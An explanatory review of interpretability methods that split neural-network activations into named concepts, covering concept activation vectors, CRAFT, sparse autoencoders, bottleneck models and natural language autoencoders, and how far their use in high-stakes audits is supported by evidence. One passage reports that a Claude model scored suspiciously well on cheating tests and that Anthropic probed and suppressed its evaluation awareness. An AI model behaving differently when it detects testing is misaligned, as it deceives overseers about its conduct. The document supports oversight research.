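# Concept decomposition for high-stakes analysis of AI models: what has been demonstrated and what has not

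## What is concept decomposition, and what would show that it works in practice?

Concept decomposition is a group of methods for studying artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind image classifiers and language models. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers on the way to an answer, and people cannot interpret those numbers directly. The methods are meant to rewrite each list as a combination of parts that people can name, such as "blood vessel damage" in an eye scan or "this is a test" in a language model. They are part of interpretability, the effort to find out what networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Researchers propose using them to check models whose errors would do serious harm, such as models used to analyze medical scans or screen job applicants, and new language models before their release.

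*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives an early medical example. It examines a network that predicts the level of diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that threatens sight. Doctors rate the disease from photographs of the retina, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most advanced), and the researchers tested whether the network relied on the signs that doctors look for. It did at level 4, but at level 1, the mild form, it also gave weight to a kind of aneurysm that points to a higher level, and it often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance. Before a clinic used this network, someone would have to decide whether its reasons were acceptable, and its overall accuracy would not show what those reasons were.

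### Activations, concepts and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, or for one piece of an input. In the simplest case, each position in the list belongs to one artificial neuron. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise. The term is broad. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), includes colours, objects and ideas.

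Early researchers looked for concepts in single neurons, in the spirit of neuroscience's neuron doctrine, the view that the individual nerve cell is the basic unit of the nervous system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts how this approach ran into trouble. Some neurons in image networks do respond to one thing, such as a curve, but many respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that becomes active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, with no shared property that anyone has found. In a language model, the mixture may be city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and for years most of them thought single neurons were too mixed to interpret,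 though that is now disputed.

The usual explanation for the mixing is superposition, the storage of more features than a network has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks, including one that stored artificial features in two dimensions. When the five features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way overlap, so when one is present, its neighbours seem faintly present too. But rare features seldom occur together, and the network can filter out much of this noise. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. These results may not carry over to large networks,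 and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

A direction here is a fixed mixture of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example of a network with three neurons, whose average activations on material about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. That mixture is a candidate for the "cat direction", and the closer a new activation lies to it, the stronger the evidence that the network is representing cats. An older finding about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language program, is consistent with this idea. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Most concept decomposition assumes that concepts are directions of this kind.

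The simplest way to use the assumption is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations from labelled examples with and without the concept. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists this confusion of correlation with cause as the standard pitfall of probing. Researchers test whether the network uses the information by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic used both methods to study evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was doing suspiciously well in tests of whether it would cheat, so the company built a probe for evaluation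 awareness and then suppressed the concept to see what would happen.

A baseline is a simpler method that researchers compare a new tool against. Here the baseline is often a linear probe, but it can also be a method that doesn't involve examining the network's internals, such as rewording a language model's instructions or training the model a little further.

### Three families of method

Some methods start from a concept that a person has named. Kim and colleagues introduced the best known of them, the concept activation vector (CAV). The analyst picks a concept, such as stripes, gathers pictures that show it, and learns the direction that separates the network's activations on those pictures from its activations on random ones. For some concepts, 30 pictures from an image search were enough. This step is the same as training a linear probe. Kim and colleagues added a measure of whether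 the network's answer (say, "zebra") becomes more likely as the activation moves along the direction. A CAV is only loosely a decomposition, since it takes one part out of the activation and leaves the rest unnamed. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the concept first, so an analyst who checks only for stripes will not find a watermark. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point for images, where the cues that matter may be local, entangled with one another, or specific to one set of pictures.

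Other methods discover concepts without labels. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces these methods from early extensions of CAVs, which dropped the need to define concepts beforehand, to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers have since applied to models as large as GPT-4. An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of a bigger one. It learns a dictionary, which is a large set of directions, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) names CAVs and SAEs as the two dominant families in work on language models. The mathematics behind SAEs is decades old, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers could run them on models with billions of parameters.

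The entries of the dictionary, called features, start unlabeled. A person or another model has to inspect what activates a feature and propose a label. Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of work into breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. A feature's label is such a hypothesis, and it can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. For example, Lan and colleagues warn that a feature may be inactive on some of the cases its label covers.

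In the remaining family, engineers build models around concepts from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on knee X-rays to predict ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then to estimate the severity of arthritis from those ten values alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that value, and the model then recalculates the severity. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to find the same ten concepts in an ordinary network, the probes had an average error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. So an ordinary network does not necessarily hold a clean version of the concepts a doctor would want to ask about. However, bottleneck models require somebody to label every concept in the training data, and the method is of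 little help to a person who has to judge a model that another organisation has already built.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

For these methods, a decision is high-stakes when an error would have serious consequences, a person or organization is accountable for the decision, and the conditions of use differ from those in the laboratory.

Explanations are useful when a problem cannot be specified completely, and high stakes alone do not make them necessary. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that aircraft collision avoidance systems work without human intervention, and nobody needs explanations of their decisions because engineers have studied the problem and validated the systems well enough. In contrast, no one can list every situation in which a driving system may fail, or every form of discrimination a lending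 model may have learned from its data. A general-purpose language model is an extreme case because its users can ask it anything.

When someone has to answer for a decision, the standard for a good explanation changes. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, and that knowing which pixels mattered does not settle this. Doctors also face legal liability, which makes disagreement among researchers harder to accept than it is in a university. Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A later study found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. A hospital that has to sign a contract this month probably can't wait for a study like that.

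Orgad and colleagues note that much of the research uses small models and simplified tasks. Many studies of language models examine how a model predicts a single next token (a word or part of one), whereas people use these models to write whole texts.

### Five grades of evidence

People accountable for a decision will want to know how strong the evidence for a method is, so we sort it into five grades. The examples are invented, and all concern an employer that wants a language model to rank job applications but worries that the model marks people down for having taken parental leave.

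1. A plausible illustration. The developer shows ten applications on which one feature is strongly active. All ten mention parental leave, and everyone in the room agrees on the label.
2. Success in a known-answer test, that is, a test on a model in which researchers planted the fact to be found. One team trains a copy of the model to penalise parental leave. A second team, which does not know what the first has planted, finds the penalty with the method.
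3. A win over the best simpler tool. Two teams get the same doctored models and the same number of hours. One uses the method. The other uses linear probes and pairs of applications that differ in a single line. The team with the method finds the penalty more often.
4. A changed real decision. The employer is about to switch the model on. The analysis turns up a penalty in the actual model, and the head of recruitment postpones the launch, which she would otherwise have approved.
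5. A better measured outcome in use. Over a year, branches that check their models with the method reject fewer qualified applicants than comparable branches that rely on ordinary checks.

A method can reach a higher grade while missing a lower one. Reaching grade four without grade two should worry people more than it reassures them, because a persuasive analysis can change a decision even if it is wrong. The test for grade four comes from Orgad and colleagues' definition of an action as a decision "that would not have been taken otherwise", so an analysis that confirms what a committee had already settled does not pass.

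Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed an earlier scale that sorts evidence by how realistic the test is. Its three levels are formal measures that involve no people, experiments with people on simplified tasks, and experiments with people on the real task. Unlike grade three, their scale does not require a method to beat one that needs fewer resources. Orgad and colleagues do ask for this, and they call comparing interpretability methods only with each other "grading on a curve".

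The retinal case is at grade one. A doctor recognised the result, and it matched a known error of the network, but Kim and colleagues report no corrected model and no clinic that acted on the finding. The same paper also includes an early grade-two test. The researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was right. A network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both, so they tested each one on pictures without captions to see which it used. For cabs and cucumbers, the two classes they report, the CAV scores closely matched the results of this test. They then showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to the network. People identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as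 often when they were wrong as when they were right.

That is a good result for CAVs compared with saliency maps, although the 50 people never saw the CAV scores. It does not reach grade three, because the researchers could already answer the question more simply and directly by removing the captions and counting the errors.

Much of the later evidence is also of the lower kind. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found that existing evaluations of SAEs on images rely largely on indirect measures or on looking at examples. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful in practice were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared what interpretability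 papers claim with what their evidence can support and found a gap in 53.5% of the claims, or 47.0% excluding cases that rested only on conventional phrasing. These figures reflect what a reader could conclude from skimming the abstract, not what the researchers believed. The annotators noted an explicit hedge in the original paper for three of the 99 claims with a gap.

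## How do the methods split activations into concepts?

There are endless ways to split an activation into parts, just as 12 is 5 + 7 and also 10 + 2, so every method needs a rule for choosing one. In some methods, a person sets the rule by supplying examples of a concept or labels for it. In others, the rule is a mathematical objective, such as a penalty on splits with many parts, and people work out afterwards what the parts mean. Two analysts who use different methods on the same network can therefore get different lists of concepts even if neither makes a mistake.

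### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues named their procedure Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The analyst supplies pictures of the concept, random pictures, and pictures of the class being studied, such as zebras, and picks a layer of the network.

At that layer, a linear classifier draws a flat boundary between the activations for the concept pictures and those for the random ones. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures' activations.

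To test whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a program calculates how the network's zebra score for each zebra picture would change if the activation moved a tiny step along the CAV. This is the directional derivative ∇h(a) · v, where a is the activation, h is the zebra score as a function of the activation, and v is the CAV. For example, a layer with only two neurons might have a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra score for one picture rises at a rate of 2 as the first neuron becomes more active and falls at a rate of 1 as the second becomes more active, the derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so slightly more "stripes" raises the score. For a second picture with rates of 1 and −1, the derivative is −0.2, so slightly more "stripes" lowers it.

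The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive. If it is positive for 140 pictures out of 200, the score is 0.70. The score counts only the sign of each derivative, so a picture for which stripes barely matter counts as much as one for which they matter a great deal. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 70% of the network's answer.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV with a TCAV score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a standard image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test filtered it out. "Striped" was consistently the most important concept among the results that passed.

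A CAV's direction also depends on the contrast pictures. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have CAVs that point in similar directions. To tell stripes from other textures, an analyst can replace the random pictures with pictures of dots and meshes. This gives a different direction, which is still called "stripes".

The examples may also contain more than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues learned a CAV from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three closest matches were pinstripes, apparently because the CAV reflected suits and ties.

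### Matrix factorisation in CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) finds concepts without requiring people to choose and label them beforehand. An earlier automatic method, ACE, cut images into segments and grouped those with similar activations, placing each segment in only one group. CRAFT allows one piece of an image to contain several concepts in different amounts.

The analyst starts with all the images that the network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong. Leaving out the mistakes would hide some of the network's biases. A program cuts the images into crops, runs the crops through the network, and stacks their activations in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per neuron. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, whose product comes as close as possible to A:

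A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

W holds the concept directions, and U holds the amount of each concept in each crop. Suppose W contains a "wheel" direction (2, 0, 1) and a "window" direction (0, 3, 1). A crop with activation (4, 3, 3) is then twice the wheel direction plus the window direction. Because the amounts can't be negative, one concept never cancels out another. Earlier work had found that people tend to recognise parts obtained this way. The method requires activations without negative values, which many image networks provide because they set negative values to zero.

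For the class "chain saw", CRAFT produced groups of crops that seemed to show the saw's engine, its blade, and four things found near a chain saw (human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks).

Some groups are hard to understand, partly because networks blend concepts together in their later layers. For these, the program takes the 10% of crops with the most of the unclear concept and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which gives narrower groups. Fel and colleagues tested this on 36 machine learning experts and 37 other volunteers. Asked whether a crop fitted better with the original group or the narrower one, both audiences chose the narrower group about three quarters of the time. In a separate task, people had to spot the odd one out among five crops. The experts' accuracy was 70% with the original groups and 75% with the narrower ones, a difference small enough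 to be chance. The other volunteers' accuracy rose from 61% to 67%.

A concept that makes sense to people may play no part in the network's answer, so CRAFT also estimates importance. The program multiplies the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, which weakens some concepts and nearly removes others. It rebuilds the activations, passes them through the rest of the network, and records how much the output varies. The importance of a concept is its total Sobol index, a measure from the study of complex models:

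S = (average variance of the output when all other concepts are held fixed) / (total variance of the output)

If the total variance is 10 and an average of 4 remains when only "blade" varies, the index for "blade" is 0.4. The index includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others, so the indices of all the concepts can add up to more than 1. Fel and colleagues prefer the index to the derivatives in TCAV because neural network derivatives are noisy, especially in layers far from the output.

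CRAFT's final output is a list of concepts, each with typical image crops, an importance score, and heatmaps that show where the concept appears. In one example, the network labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A conventional heatmap showed where the important pixels were. CRAFT linked the answer to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", and Fel and colleagues suggest that the network had learned the "ski pants" concept from pictures of people clearing snow.

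The factorisation generally has more than one solution, and the algorithm stops at one that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best overall. Fel and colleagues found that results varied little between runs, but they can't guarantee this. The method also needs enough images of the class, which is a problem where data are scarce.

### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of a dictionary

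An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, with one strength for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each entry by its strength and adds up the results to get a rebuilt activation, x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version as

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

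x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here the W's are tables of learned weights, the b's are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activations:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ·Σ|z|

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalizes the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

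A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose an eye-scan network has the activation x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three entries: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Call them "bleeding", "fatty deposits" and "diabetic damage". There are two simple ways to rebuild x exactly:

- "bleeding" at strength 3 and "fatty deposits" at strength 4, since 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4);
- "diabetic damage" at strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

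Both splits have zero error, so the penalty determines which one is chosen. The total strength is 7 for the first split, 5 for the second, and somewhere in between for mixtures of the two, so the second is chosen. The analyst therefore sees one active feature, "diabetic damage", and no sign of bleeding or fatty deposits.

That choice follows from the training objective and from the dictionary having a third entry, not from anything about the eye or how the network uses these numbers. In practice, training also determines the entries. If bleeding and deposits often occur together in these proportions, an entry for the combination reduces the penalty each time, so training will tend to produce one whether or not the network treats the combination as a single thing. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether features match what a network computes.

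(All three entries have length 1. Without some such limit, training could lower the penalty for free by making the entries longer and the strengths smaller.)

The penalty also makes the trained SAE's strengths too low. With λ = 1, the loss for "diabetic damage" at strength 5 is 0 + 5 = 5. At strength 4.5, the rebuilt activation is slightly wrong, but the loss falls to 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem with a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, setting the rest to zero. The analyst chooses k directly, for example 32 or 128.

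TopK still needs a rule for choosing a split, but it uses a different one. In the example, k = 1 allows only "diabetic damage". With k = 2, both splits have a loss of zero, so the objective does not rank one above the other.

The encoder has to learn which of several overlapping entries to suppress, and it has to do so in one quick calculation. If it only multiplied x by each entry, the three entries would get strengths of 3, 4 and 5. With all three active, the decoder would return (6, 8), twice the right answer. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, use no encoder. Their program searches for the best strengths separately for each input, with the same kind of penalty. They note that this avoids an encoder's limited capacity and the risk that the encoder fails on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

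A lower loss doesn't always mean better concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry each, but it would just be a list of the activations, and nobody would learn anything from it. They also found no single best value of k in their experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model. A higher k generally made features harder to describe as simple patterns of words, but made it easier to find features for known concepts, such as the language of a text.

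Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million entries, for 40 billion tokens on activations from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. At this size, many entries can go dead, meaning they stop activating altogether. An earlier SAE with 34 million entries had only 12 million in use, and in Gao and colleagues' tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of entries were dead. They reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE by starting the encoder as a copy of the dictionary and adding a term to the loss that keeps training dead entries. Even so, when they put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-4, its predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

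### Concept bottleneck models and corrections by hand

A concept bottleneck model has the split into concepts built in. One part, g, turns the input x into concept values, and another part, f, turns those values into the answer, f(g(x)).

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train such a model. In the independent version, f learns from the concept values that radiologists recorded, and g learns separately to predict those values from the X-ray. In the sequential version, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including their errors. In the joint version, f and g learn at the same time, and a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in the final answer.

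Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts for each knee X-ray reduced the typical error in the severity grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The experiment shows how much correct corrections help, but no doctor took part, so it did not test whether a busy radiologist would notice the errors and fix them correctly.

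The results depended on how the model was trained. The independent version was the most accurate when all ten values were corrected. It was slightly worse than the others when none were, because its second part had not been trained on the first part's errors. In a joint model that gave little weight to the concepts (λ = 0.01), replacing predicted values with true ones slightly increased the error. The value labelled "bone spur" in such a model no longer quite matches what a radiologist means by the term. Corrections also helped less when f was a simple linear model, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

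They also trained models to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The best bottleneck model got 19.9% of the birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, though, the best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

If the list of concepts is incomplete, engineers can add a side channel that carries information directly from the input to the answer. But the side channel may also carry a concept that a user is trying to correct, so the correction may not have its full effect.

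Most later work tries to avoid the labelling. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists versions that analyse a model after training, and others in which a language model proposes and refines the concepts. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, use no concept labels in training. They attach small modules to several layers of a language model, and each module reduces the activations to a few values. The final prediction depends on these values, which are named later. Accuracy was close to an ordinary model's on a task with toxic comments, but the version trained end to end did worse at recognising emotions in text, especially rare ones.

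Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, did something similar for images. They put an SAE in the middle of an image classifier and passed only the rebuilt activations to the later layers. They also restricted the layers so that the score for a class is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one picture of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3% of the score. FaCT calculates these contributions directly, whereas CRAFT has to estimate them by disturbing the network. But the classifier has to be built this way from the start, so FaCT can't explain a network that is already in use.

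### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to three of the company's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA uses two more language models, which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

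Language models normally receive text, so the verbaliser's instructions include a placeholder token for the activation. A program replaces the numbers that would normally represent that token with the activation. The reconstructor uses only the original model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a linear calculation.

Untrained copies produce nonsense because they have never received an activation in this form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, collect the activation at the last token, and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the text up to that point. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the pair typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average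 activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The main training then drops the summaries. For each activation, the verbaliser writes descriptions, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from them, and a program measures the squared error. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce this error. The verbaliser affects the error only through the words it picks, so it learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different descriptions and those that lead to a lower error earn a higher reward and become more likely. The NLAs in the study explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if every reconstruction were the average activation.

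This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In principle, the two models could develop a private code in which "Tuesday" stands for anger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start to prevent this, along with a penalty that keeps the verbaliser's use of language from drifting too far. The descriptions stay readable and keep the style of the original summaries, but they contain confabulations, false details that the model makes up. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and repeated points.

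Analysts can also steer a model by editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two rebuilt activations as a steering direction. When they added enough of it to the model's activation, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. This result is evidence that this description captured something the model used. Anthropic has also used NLAs to audit models before release.

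An NLA is an unusual decomposition because it describes an activation in a paragraph instead of as a sum of parts with strengths. The paragraph can express a relation, such as "the user is writing in English but is probably a native speaker of Russian", which a list of active features can only suggest. However, it does not show how much of the activation each claim accounts for.

### The Jacobian lens

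In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, another method, which reads out the concepts that a language model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how much each number in one set changes when each number in another set changes slightly. TCAV uses derivatives along one chosen direction, whereas the lens averages whole Jacobians over many positions in text. This produces a fixed linear calculation for each layer that turns an activation into a readout of tokens. Users don't have to supply examples of a concept, but the readout can express only what fits into single tokens.

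Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a revision from October 2026. Some positions in a text contribute very noisy derivatives, which spoil the average. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate average for each cluster, and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. The revised lens also filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but the update presents its results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

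### How features get their names

For CAVs and the original bottleneck models, researchers name the concepts in advance, but the resulting direction or value may not match the name. CRAFT and SAEs produce unnamed parts that someone has to name afterwards. At one minute per feature, naming all 16 million features in the largest SAE of Gao and colleagues would take one person more than 130 years of full-time work, so researchers have turned to automatic naming.

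Researchers usually interpret a feature by showing a language model texts that activate it, asking for an explanation, and checking how well the explanation predicts where the feature is active. This check can be too lenient. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" got a high score, although it also covers "bus stop" and "stop sign".

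Recall and precision separate these cases. Recall is the share of the feature's activity that the explanation covers, and precision is how often the feature is active when the explanation applies. Suppose "stop" occurs 100 times in a set of texts and the feature is active for ten of them, all after "don't" or "can't". The explanation "stop" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The scoring method depended mostly on recall. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, where features are more specific. Measuring precision properly is very expensive when a model like GPT-4 has to predict each feature's activity.

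They therefore tried a method that takes less compute and describes features as short word patterns. A program takes a text that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then replaces the remaining words with a blank, one at a time, to see which ones matter. For one feature, the resulting pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was nearly always right but missed almost half of the activity. For another, the pattern was useless, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. That second feature may still have a clear meaning that simple word patterns can't express.

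Ranjbar and colleagues name the values in their model in several steps. A program collects typical phrases and examples for each value. A language model then proposes a short name and, in a separate step, acts as referee. The researchers then check whether the evidence supports the name. They warn that generated names can sound plausible when the evidence is weak, and that a convincing name may mislead users about what the model has learned. They test separately whether the model uses the concept, by removing the values that most support a prediction and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of random values.

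Another option is to match directions to an existing list of labels. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) does this for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. The method takes the average activation for each class of labelled pictures, such as beagles, and pairs each concept direction with exactly one class so that the total similarity is as high as possible. This is quick and requires no judgement, but it names even a direction that doesn't closely resemble any class.

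Existing lists can also be too short. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared their concepts with a set of human-labelled object parts, some concepts had no counterpart. One was active for the masts of ships, which the labels left out, and another for the blaze on a dog's face, which the labels were too coarse to distinguish.

Schnake and colleagues avoid the problem by using dictionaries whose entries have a known meaning from the start. These dictionaries describe the input, such as the pixels of an image, rather than the network's activations. In one test on handwritten digits, the researchers compared a learned dictionary of 800 entries with a standard dictionary of about 10,000 patterns, each defined by easily understood properties such as angle, size and position. The standard dictionary had nearly twice the reconstruction error (0.032 compared with 0.017), even though it was more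 than 12 times as large.

### What the methods cost

The methods differ greatly in how much they require from people and from computers.

| Method | Labels | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Examples of each concept; 30 pictures were enough in some cases | Hundreds of small linear classifiers for each concept |
| CRAFT | None for concepts | One factorisation per class, then many runs of the network's later layers |
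| SAE | None in training; names afterwards | A long training run, with 40 billion tokens for the largest SAE on GPT-4 |
| Concept bottleneck model | Every concept for every training example in the original version | Training the model itself |
| NLA | None from people; summaries by a language model for the warm start | Training two language models, then generating text for every activation |
| Jacobian lens | None | Derivatives at many positions in text, then one linear calculation per layer |

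Labeling is the most laborious part of building the original bottleneck models. Radiologists had to assess ten concepts in each of the 36,369 knee examples, more than 360,000 values in total. The bird data contain 11,788 photographs with 112 attributes each, about 1.3 million values. These labels were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced each one with the majority value for its species. If most crows were labeled as having black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow.

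Concept labels can also save money by reducing the number of X-rays needed for training. A bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the X-ray data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues point out that a new X-ray may require an invasive or expensive procedure, whereas a doctor already reading one can add a few concept labels at little extra cost.

SAEs mainly require computing power, and larger models require more of it. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and larger dictionaries need more training data. On GPT-4, the number of training tokens grew roughly with the size of the dictionary to the power of 0.65, so a dictionary ten times as large needs about 4.5 times as many tokens. Once trained, an SAE can process a new activation with a single quick calculation. An NLA needs a full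 language model to write a new description for each activation, so reading every token of a long conversation means generating thousands of paragraphs.

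## Do the extracted concepts reflect what the model computes?

People usually trust an SAE because it reconstructs activations accurately and its features' labels fit the examples that activate them. Neither shows that the model itself computes the quantity a feature represents and uses it in later layers.

A dictionary may rebuild activations well just because it is large. Suppose activations consist of two numbers and the dictionary has 72 entries, spaced 5 degrees apart around a circle. These entries don't depend on any data, yet every activation lies within 2.5 degrees of one of them, so a single entry can rebuild at least 99.8% of the activation's squared length. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so an SAE has to combine entries, but it has tens of thousands to choose from.

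Labels may fit because of regularities in the text. Activations carry information about recognisable things in the input, such as dates and place names, and a method that sorts activations into groups can find these even if the network does not use them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found features in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* also points out that the usual scores for labels measure the program that writes the label as well as the feature, and that the two are hard to separate.

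### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They picked 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. For every true feature, they looked for the dictionary entry with the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular).

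In the simpler setting, where all features were equally common, three of the four types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the other setting, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in practice. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An analyst who saw only the explained variance could not have told which SAE recovered the most features.

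An SAE can miss many features and still score well because a small share of features accounts for most occurrences. In this setting, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss that entire half and lose almost no explained variance. This is a serious gap for a high-stakes decision, because the analyst may be looking for something that rarely happens.

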